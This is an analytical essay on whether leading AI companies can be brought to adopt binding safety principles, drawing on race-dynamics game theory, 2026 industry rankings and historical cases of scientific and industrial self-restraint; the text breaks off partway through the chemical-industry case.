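# Whether leading AI developers can be brought to accept ethical principles for AI research

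## The question and the developers it concerns

Governments, learned societies and AI companies have published many statements of how AI research should be done. Their principles may include testing a system before releasing it, leaving grave decisions to humans, or slowing down when safety work falls behind. Most of these statements have no legal force, so they have an effect only if the people doing the research accept them.

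Following a strict principle can mean holding back a product for months or losing a customer to a rival. The companies closest to the most advanced AI have the most to lose, and they may refuse. They will accept a mild principle, but often because it describes what they already do, in which case their agreement changes nothing. The good a principle does is roughly the share of leading research that actually follows it multiplied by the difference it makes to that research. A text that every leading company signs but none has to act on therefore does no good, and a demanding text that only university departments sign does almost none. Whether a principle can be both demanding and acceptable to the leading companies is an empirical question, and people who follow the industry closely disagree about it.

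Each developer is under pressure to cut precautions because a rival might otherwise get ahead. Because of this pressure, usually called race dynamics, a company that sincerely favours a principle may still decline to be the only one following it.

Early strategic writing on advanced AI addressed the problem indirectly. *AI risk & opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), posted on the web forum LessWrong on 1 April 2012, lists 25 open questions. Luke Muehlhauser then ran the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. None of the 25 questions is about how to make ethical principles acceptable to the leading teams. The nearest are question 4, on reducing the risk of an AI arms race, and question 8, on how people worried about such risks should deal with governments and corporations. Under question 8, Muehlhauser wondered whether Eric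 Drexler's dealings with the US government over molecular nanotechnology held any lessons. Question 13 is how anyone could be sure that a "Friendly AI" team, one that aims to build AI that is good for humanity, would be altruistic. Question 19 is how hard it would be to stabilise the world so that such work could go slowly.

Questions 13 and 17, the latter on how much a Friendly AI team must spend on security, suggest that Muehlhauser pictured well-meaning people building the AI themselves. Such a team would need good motives and good security, but nobody would have to bargain with it over principles. This is an inference from a bare list, though, and *AI Risk & Opportunity* opens by inviting readers to suggest more questions, so the omission proves little about what he thought important. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark later drafted a statement of research priorities that ranged from economics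 and law to computer security. They acknowledged feedback from Muehlhauser and from Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, so by then someone who ran a leading laboratory was commenting on what AI research should aim at. It is harder to say which limits a laboratory like his would accept, and that question has become pressing as a few companies have pulled ahead of everyone else.

### Which companies are at the frontier

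A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Leading AI companies*, a data collection from the research institute Epoch AI, starts by noting that a handful of companies and laboratories build the most powerful systems. Which companies belong to this group depends on the measure used, and lately it has also changed from month to month.

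Test scores are the most direct evidence of which developers lead. The firm Artificial Analysis runs models through a common set of tests and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six laboratories with a model above 50 points in mid-July, up from two in early June. For most of the period since late 2022, one or two laboratories had held the top of the index. Google was not among the six, but on 28 October it announced Gemini 4 Carbon and claimed first place with it, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it in November. OpenAI took second place with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. However, the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But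 Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models tie at 62 if Fable 5.2 is run one notch below its maximum setting.

Another ranking comes from the site Arena, where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary, gave the standings for 16 to 22 November. Google, Meta and Anthropic held all of the top ten places. OpenAI had none, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came 22nd. On Arena's separate list for web-page design, OpenAI had four of the top ten places and China's Alibaba had one. IT之家 warns that these votes reflect users' preferences and do not measure ability in any absolute sense.

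Computing power is a slower-changing sign of which developers lead, and it is useful because a company needs a great deal of it to train the next model. Epoch AI names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI as the "five most resource-rich frontier developers." It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic probably had more than a million. It says it is unsure about Google DeepMind and Meta, because their parent companies own huge numbers of chips and use only some of them for frontier work.

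| Developer | Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | Arena overall top ten, November 2026 | Epoch AI's five by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | 59 | no | yes |
| Moonshot AI | 57 | no | no |
| xAI (also SpaceXAI) | 54 | no | yes |
| Meta | 51 | yes | yes |
| Z.ai | 51 | no | no |
| Google DeepMind | not above 50 | yes | yes |

Only Anthropic and Meta pass all three tests, but OpenAI and Google are clearly major developers too, so no single column is reliable on its own. Judging by all the evidence, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind belong on any list for late 2026, since each held first or second place on the main index within a few weeks of the others. Meta and xAI also belong on it, because their models are close behind and they have the computing power to stay close. Moonshot AI and Z.ai are harder to place. Their July scores were as good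 as those of some of the five, but Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Test scores may also overstate the capabilities of Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Epoch AI, which runs its own capabilities index, cautions that developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests. It sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do this more aggressively than others. Moonshot AI and Z.ai both publish such models. It seems fair to place them at the edge of the frontier, close enough that a principle that ignored them would be incomplete.

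### Why the weaker teams cannot carry a principle alone

New dangers tend to appear first in the most capable model. If that model can find and exploit software flaws that no earlier system could, its developer's conduct determines how the world first encounters that ability, even if every less advanced developer has promised to be careful.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that in a given year the leading developer has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and each of four weaker developers has a 0.5% chance, all independent. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95 × 0.995⁴, or about 6.9%. If the four weaker developers all follow a principle that halves their risk, the total falls to 5.9%. If only the leader follows it, the total falls to 4.4%.

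The result depends on the assumption that danger rises steeply with capability. That is plausible for attacks on well-defended computer systems, but much less so for mass-produced fraud, where last year's model is good enough and many smaller companies together matter at least as much as the leader. Weaker teams also catch up. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed as well on cyber tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A precaution that only the leaders take therefore provides a limited period before others reach the same point, whether or not they ever join, while leaving it to the followers alone means acting half a year too late. Because first place changed hands within weeks in the autumn of 2026, the whole leading group needs to accept the principles, not just the company that leads today.

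### Principles, commitments, frameworks and laws

People use the word "principle" for several kinds of text, and a company can accept one kind while rejecting another.

A governing principle is a stated standard for how AI research or development should go. It is more general than a rule and is not in itself law. The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, which Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others helped to develop, include the view that prudence at the frontier is common sense, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). On its own, that statement is too general to show whether a particular release has breached it. This generality is partly deliberate, since the drafters did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

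A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to do something that no law requires of it. One example followed a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He argued for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of model capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Among other steps, he asked for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied publicly that his company would do the same, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. This is much more definite than a call for prudence, because it is possible to check whether the evaluators arrive.

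In a safety framework, a company sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 assessment, which rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for both biological and chemical capabilities and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards so far. The framework turns the general idea that more dangerous models need more protection into a procedure with levels and required safeguards. OpenAI itself writes the framework, decides which level a model has reached, and can revise the text.

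A law, such as the European Union's AI Act, differs from all of these in that a public authority can enforce it against a company that never agreed to it. The same duties can be voluntary before they are legally binding. In September 2024, more than a hundred companies, including Google and Microsoft, signed the EU's AI Pact, a voluntary commitment to start applying the Act early, according to Biometric Update's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact*. The Act had entered into force that August, with provisions due to apply two years later, so a signatory that backed out in the meantime would have broken a promise but not the law.

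### Four degrees of acceptance

A company can "accept" a principle in at least four senses. It can endorse the principle by praising it, adopt it as company policy, carry it out by acting on it, or keep it by continuing to act on it when doing so hurts the company.

The reactions to Amodei's essay show how easily these are confused. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", and Hassabis also endorsed the essay. International Business Times then described embedded evaluators as a constraint that all four companies said they accept. That overstates xAI's position, since Musk's post expressed agreement but contained no undertaking. Altman did give an undertaking, which goes further than endorsement and becomes adoption once OpenAI makes it policy.

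The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical case where a frontier developer accepts the principle "no release before outside testing".

Endorsement is easy to establish, since a signature on a joint text or a dated statement by someone entitled to speak for the company is enough. But an observer can infer almost nothing from it about future conduct, because the principle's main words are still open to interpretation. "Release" might mean only a public launch, or it might include a preview for selected customers. An "outside" tester might be a contractor whom the company pays and can dismiss, and "testing" might mean an afternoon with the model.

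Adoption closes some of these gaps. The evidence of adoption is a policy document, with a version number and a date, in which the company defines the terms and names a person who can stop a launch. It helps if the document also specifies who may amend it and whether the company must announce changes. A strict principle can also quietly become a mild one at this stage, because two companies may adopt the same five words with definitions so different that only one has to change its plans.

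An observer needs records of individual releases to find out whether the company follows the principle. For each model, the records should give the date testers gained access and the date of release, include confirmation from the testers themselves, and show that the version they tested was the one released. Complete records matter more than detailed ones, since five thorough test reports leave four models unaccounted for if the company released nine that year. Following the principle is also weak evidence that the company believes in it, since the company may have other reasons, such as large customers insisting on outside tests.

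It is hardest to establish that a company has kept the principle. Suppose the testers ask for three more weeks in a month like July 2026, when Artificial Analysis counted four frontier launches in eight days. If the company waits while its rivals sell, the delay is evidence that it is keeping the principle, provided it would otherwise have launched. Outsiders can seldom be sure of this, because products slip for many reasons and a company whose model wasn't ready has a strong incentive to call the delay a safety measure. Internal documents from the time would help, as would a tester's account of what the company wanted to do. A breach is much easier to recognise, because the model is on sale before the tests are finished. Even a company with a clean record is untested if keeping the principle has never been expensive for it.

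Whether the imaginary company waits those three weeks may depend on what it expects other developers to do. If each developer would rather wait when its rivals wait and launch when they don't, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game. How much a company in that position loses by keeping a principle depends partly on what its competitors do. It may offer only a conditional commitment, which takes effect or lapses depending on their actions.

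## How competition raises the cost of keeping a principle

How much a developer loses by keeping a principle depends on how close its rivals are and how bad it would be for the company if one of them got ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this situation.

### The race model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

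A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If μ is large, the gaps in capability between teams are usually larger than that, so cutting corners gains little. If μ is close to zero, the teams are nearly equal, and even a tiny shortcut can decide the race.

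Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can gain by changing only its own. The calculation is simplest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams choose the same s and one considers lowering its own by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e, because the project succeeds with probability s either way and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The gain is therefore εse/μ.
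- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The cost is ε/n.

The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses total safety.

The model has two more cases. When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. When every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins. It chooses s = Δ/e, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, because the runner-up would gain by undercutting any higher safety level. A leader with e = 1 and a lead of 0.1 therefore runs a 90% risk of disaster.

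Putting numbers into the three formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Weight of skill μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less hostility lowers the risk in every case. Adding teams usually raises it, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams cut precautions and the best of many teams is seldom weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

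The effect of knowledge was unexpected. It is always safest for teams to know nobody's strength, not even their own. Whether it is worse for them to know only their own strength or everybody's depends on how hostile they are to each other and how much skill matters.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Dropping precautions increases a team's speed at a fixed rate, the first team to build AI wins the whole prize, and the race happens only once. Teams can't respond when a rival cuts corners, and there are no agreements between them, although the paper suggests that better coordination might let teams escape the equilibrium.

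The finding about knowledge is the one most likely to mislead if applied to the companies of 2026. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite result, using a model in which two firms continuously adjust their speed and react to each other. If new AI models stay hidden until deployment, a firm can build a lead before its rival notices, which makes a slower pace harder to sustain. The two papers are compatible because they deal with different kinds of knowledge. Learning that a rival is close behind tempts a company to cut corners, while seeing what the rival is doing lets the company respond if the rival breaks a promise. The second kind probably matters more to frontier developers, because they release several models a year and compete repeatedly.

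### Two companies and one promise

Teams in the race model choose a degree of safety. A company that has accepted a principle often has a blunter choice, to keep it or drop it. Suppose two similar companies have both promised outside testing before release, and each values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps | 10 | 2 |
| Company drops | 8 | 5 |

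Each company would rather keep the promise if its rival keeps it (10 against 8) and drop it if its rival drops it (5 against 2), so this is an assurance game. Let p be the probability that the rival keeps its promise. Keeping the promise is worth 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p. Dropping it is worth 8p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 3p. Keeping it is the better choice only if p is above 0.6. A company that sees a 50% chance of its rival keeping the promise will drop the principle, even though it would prefer that both kept it.

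Now suppose a company that keeps the promise alone gets 4 instead of 2. Keeping is then worth 4 + 6p and becomes the better choice once p reaches one third, so the company no longer needs to think its rival is more likely than not to keep its promise.

The outcome changes if a company gains a large advantage by being the only one to drop the promise. Suppose a company that keeps the promise alone gets 2 again, while one that drops it alone gets 12. Each company then does better by dropping the promise, whether its rival keeps it (12 against 10) or drops it (5 against 2). Trust doesn't help, because a company gains by dropping the promise even when it is certain its rival will keep it. Both companies therefore drop it and get 5 each, although they could have had 10 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

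A penalty of 4 for dropping the principle reverses the result. It cuts the lone dropper's payoff from 12 to 8 and each company's payoff when both drop from 5 to 1, so keeping the principle is better whatever the rival does. But the penalty has to be fairly reliable. If inspectors caught only half of all breaches, the expected penalty would be 2, and dropping would again be better unless the company was certain that its rival would keep the principle.

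### Five ways to make keeping easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield analysed this kind of table in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while they worked at OpenAI. They name five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely, one for the probability p and one for each of the four payoffs. The table below starts from the first version of the example, where p has to reach 0.6, and changes one payoff at a time by two points.

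| Factor | What it refers to | Change | Probability p needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | How likely the rival seems to keep | p itself rises | 0.60 |
| Shared upside | Both keep | 10 to 12 | 0.43 |
| Low exposure | The lone keeper | 2 to 4 | 0.33 |
| Low advantage | The lone dropper | 8 to 6 | 0.43 |
| Shared downside | Both drop | 5 to 3 | 0.33 |

Trust doesn't change the threshold, but it makes a company more likely to meet it. Changes to exposure and shared downside have the largest effect on companies that distrust each other, because those payoffs matter only if the rival drops the principle. The shared downside can be increased without making a disaster worse. Askell and colleagues point out that customers increase it by paying less for unsafe products, and courts increase it by awarding damages for the harm those products do.

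The factors also influence each other. If one company shows that it trusts another, the other has reason to trust it in return, and distrust spreads in the same way. Close competition increases what a company can gain by dropping its precautions while its rival keeps them.

The table is a simplification, as the paper acknowledges. Cooperation comes in degrees, a company may neglect safety without ever deciding to, and an agreement may be too vague for anyone to tell whether a rival has broken it. According to the paper, considering only a single round also makes cooperation look harder than it is, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against a breach.

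### Whether developers are in the better game or the worse one

Promises and reassurance can be enough if a developer that drops the principle alone gets something like 8, but if it gets something like 12, only changing the payoffs will help. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 disagree about which payoff is closer to the truth.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the answer depends on the level of danger. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1, while each firm can advance its capability at any speed from 0 to 1. Once the leading firm is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and find two cut-off points.

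When the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), it is too small to hold either firm back, and steady pacing by both is impossible. When it is above (1 − g)α, a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that always races. Between these two thresholds, the firms play an assurance game over time, in which racing and pacing are both stable and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

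With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. The paper's example uses a hazard of 0.9, close to the upper cut-off. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races too. Slowing down alone reduces its earnings by only about 1.5%, but a firm that cares only about profit will still race.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic. Gan models three developers who each choose what share of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. The period runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the developers race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule set to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and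 the chance would fall to 6%.

Gan explains the gap by calculating how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a developer will accept it. Under a common rule, the required reduction is 0.25% a month, the rate at which the developers discount later profits. A developer that races counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, because its two rivals bear the rest, so the required reduction rises to 0.75%. It also hopes to win customers and market leadership by arriving early, which adds another 7.5 percentage points. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times what the three would require if they decided together.

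One developer's restraint therefore achieves little in this model. If one developer slows to the coordinated pace, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of the improvement a common rule would bring. Gan also finds that a voluntary promise to slow down would not hold, since each developer would gain by speeding up again.

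Gan assumes the 75% chance, which comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the required reduction in hazard is about 7 times the coordinated figure rather than 33 times.

The papers seem to disagree mainly because of timing. In Gan's model, developers choose one research share and stick to it, so nobody can punish a rival for speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, either firm can return to racing as soon as it sees the other do so, and this threat keeps both slow. Gan's result is the better guide if breaches stay hidden for months, and Fudenberg and Koh's is better if breaches are discovered quickly. Fudenberg and Koh give embedded evaluators, which Amodei proposed, as an example of how firms might shorten the delay in detecting breaches.

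### Voluntary commitments that bind those who make them

In evolutionary game theory, players try out strategies and tend to copy whoever is doing best, rather than calculating an equilibrium. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a population of 100 developers who race in pairs. Precautions cost money, and a developer that ignores them moves s times as fast but may suffer a disaster that destroys everything it has gained.

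The outcome without any commitments depends on the probability of that disaster. If an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, there are three ranges:

- Below 33%, risk-taking spreads, and the developers as a group are better off for it.
- Between 33% and 78%, the group would be better off with safe development, but risk-taking spreads anyway.
- Above 78%, safe development spreads without help.

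Punishing every unsafe act helps in the middle range, but in the lowest range it can suppress risk-taking that would have benefited the group. Regulators often don't know which range they are in. Han and colleagues therefore let each pair of developers sign a safety commitment, which takes effect only if both agree. If a developer signs and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to sign may take risks openly without being punished.

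This gave good results at all three levels of danger. When the danger was low, developers who openly took risks dominated. When it was intermediate, the most successful developers signed, kept their word, punished cheats, and took no precautions if the other side refused to sign. When it was high, developers took precautions without signing anything.

The word "voluntary" in the paper's title applies only to signing. Developers who sign and then cheat face a sanction, whereas a company can usually withdraw an ordinary public promise without paying a fine. The result depends on how strong the sanction is. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as it slowed the cheat, some developers signed with no intention of complying. A weaker penalty from the outside institution also helped less in the middle range. Developers must also be able to see a breach.

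Another limit of this model matters more for frontier AI. In the model, a disaster hurts the developer that took the risk, and the payoffs exclude everyone outside the industry. The conclusion that risk-taking is sometimes best for the group therefore does not apply to dangers that fall mainly on the public.

### Safety as a commercial advantage

All these models treat precautions as a cost, but precautions may also help a company sell its products. Askell and colleagues set out the usual economic argument that safety is profitable. Customers who can tell safe products from unsafe ones will pay more for the safe ones, and a company that releases a dangerous product risks damage to its reputation, lawsuits and stricter regulation. Being first is not always an advantage either, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

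If this is right, the payoffs can change enough to remove the problem. In the first version of the example, if a developer that alone keeps the principle wins cautious customers worth 3, it gets 5 instead of 2. Keeping the principle is then at least as good as dropping it, whatever the rival does.

Askell and colleagues doubt that the market will do as much to make AI safe. Buyers can hardly judge the safety of a complex neural network when even its developers struggle to. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. Drug companies compete hard without racing to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make safety failures costly for them.

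Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, distinguishes a firm that supplies a language model from the competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value of the safety it creates. Frontier developers are often in the supplier's position, so the commercial argument for investing in safety is weaker for them than for their business customers.

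Customer demand also supports some principles better than others. Customers notice a model that leaks their data or insults their users, so a company would fix those faults even without a principle. Customers have much less reason to pay extra for protection against a rare catastrophe, and pacing makes them wait longer for the next model.

### Companies are made up of people

Askell and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that companies seek only profit. They regard this as a worst case rather than a plausible description, since many of the people who run, invest in and work for companies care how the products affect others. They also worry that describing companies this way could encourage companies to behave accordingly.

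The example can include such motives. If dropping a principle would drive away staff whose loss lowers the company's payoff by 1, dropping is worth 7 against a rival that keeps the principle and 4 against one that drops it. Keeping is then at least as good as dropping if the rival keeps with a probability of only 0.4. But divided motives can also make dropping more attractive. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's launch may value being the only one to drop at 12, even when it is worth 8 to the company. Gan, Tsoy, and Fudenberg and Koh all treat each company as a single decision-maker, so their work does not show which effect is stronger.

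Experiments give some idea of how people behave under this pressure. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development always earns more in that round, but every unsafe choice raises the risk of losing everything at the end. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a one-in-five chance of stopping after each, so nobody knows which round will be the last.

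*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on human players in a race of this general type. Their choices depended partly on the opponent's earlier moves, and players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Willingness to take risks did not alone explain the results. The findings fit the assurance game fairly well, and they suggest that a developer is most likely to abandon a principle when it has just fallen behind. In the autumn of 2026, that was a different company every few weeks. However, the players had much less at stake than a chief executive does, and no board or safety team to answer to.

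### Nobody knows the payoffs

A company can't know in advance what it would gain by being first, so it has to act on a guess. If it thinks a company that drops the principle alone is equally likely to get 8 or 12, the average is 10, and keeping the principle is worthwhile only if the rival is certain to keep it too. The important question is whether companies overestimate the gain.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about rivalry between states, argues that the winner of a race would not obviously gain a decisive advantage over the losers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also deals with countries, and its payoffs resemble those of Armstrong and colleagues. A player that loses a race without a disaster gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Self-interest can favour a moratorium if W is small or if it is very uncertain whether racing would bring victory.

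*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes instead that the company in second place gets almost none of the market. As an example, suppose the market is worth 100, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, an unsafe system causes a loss of 200, and development costs 10. Under the paper's formula, the first company's expected payoff is 60 if it takes the whole market, but only 15 if the follower can win half. The frontier in 2026 looks more like the second case, since several developers are earning revenue at once, but that could change if one of them pulled far ahead.

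The results of Gan's calculations depend heavily on this guess. In the baseline, the prize for winning makes up half of what the industry stands to gain. If it is a quarter, and nothing else changes, racing developers put about 8% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If it is three quarters, they race as fast as the model allows and the chance rises to 81%. Askell and colleagues list correcting such mistaken beliefs among their strategies for improving cooperation. Correcting them would help only where companies overestimate the prize, and nobody has yet measured its size.

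## Earlier scientists and industries that set their own limits

Scientists and companies have sometimes limited their own work even when they stood to lose by it. Four twentieth-century attempts to do this had very different outcomes.

### Fission secrecy, 1939–1940

In the winter of 1938–39 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction could sustain itself and perhaps power a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions for years. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), he suggested in 1935 that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien.

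By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, without a job. When he asked for secrecy, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem. In *The Intellectual Migration* he recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission released neutrons. Weart describes a more tentative letter, in which Szilard wrote that steps might be needed and that he would send a cable if people agreed on any. No cable came for weeks. Fermi also wrote to Joliot about uranium without mentioning secrecy, so the French concluded that the idea had been dropped. They published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

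The Columbia physicists had found the same. Fermi believed that publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. At the end of March, Szilard and his friends proposed a detailed scheme to the French. Scientists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date to establish who was first but delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, and a rival group in Washington promised to hold back future papers.

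That left the French, and on 7 April Joliot refused. He believed in openness on principle, but Weart also lists more practical reasons. The French doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose both the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They expected copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had announced the French result. In terms of the assurance game, the French thought their rivals were unlikely to keep the promise and that they would lose a lot by keeping it alone. Weart thinks they might have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

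On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

A similar scheme worked a year later. By then the war had stopped British, French and German laboratories from publishing, so the Americans no longer needed French agreement. Columbia persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so suits reactors. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and abandoned it. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, working through a National Academy of Sciences committee, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee released the harmless ones and held back the rest, promising to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled all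 American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

Breaches were easy to see because they appeared in journals. But the physicists limited only what they published and continued their experiments, so the case is better evidence that competitors can agree to keep dangerous knowledge to themselves than that they can agree to slow down.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

Biologists accepted a limit on their experiments in 1974, soon after they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

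In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards matched to the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines in 1976. Laboratories that wanted its grants had to comply, but private companies did not. AI researchers met at the same site in 2017 to draw up the Asilomar AI Principles.

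The moratorium's main burden was delay, which everyone in the field shared. Few researchers had commercial interests yet, since Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique, started only in 1976. A scientist who broke the moratorium could gain little credit without publishing, and publishing would have exposed the breach. Researchers generally observed the pause, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years as fears subsided. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) credits the conference with doing much to keep research from advancing faster than the understanding of its risks. However, the pause was short and narrow, and the scientists who observed it could expect to resume most of their work. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence about whether they would have accepted a limit lasting years.

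### Responsible Care, from 1989

The American chemical industry had far more money at stake. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged every company's reputation, because most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association therefore made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its roughly 180 member firms.

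Members had to follow ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required each company to reduce its waste continually but let it decide by how much. Each year the company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, which nobody outside the company had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but never had, partly because competition law restricts the penalties that rival companies can impose on one another.

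King and Lenox tested the programme against emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated, for each branch of the industry in each year, how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than this counted as a poor performer. They then averaged the scores of each firm's plants and measured how that average changed from year to year.

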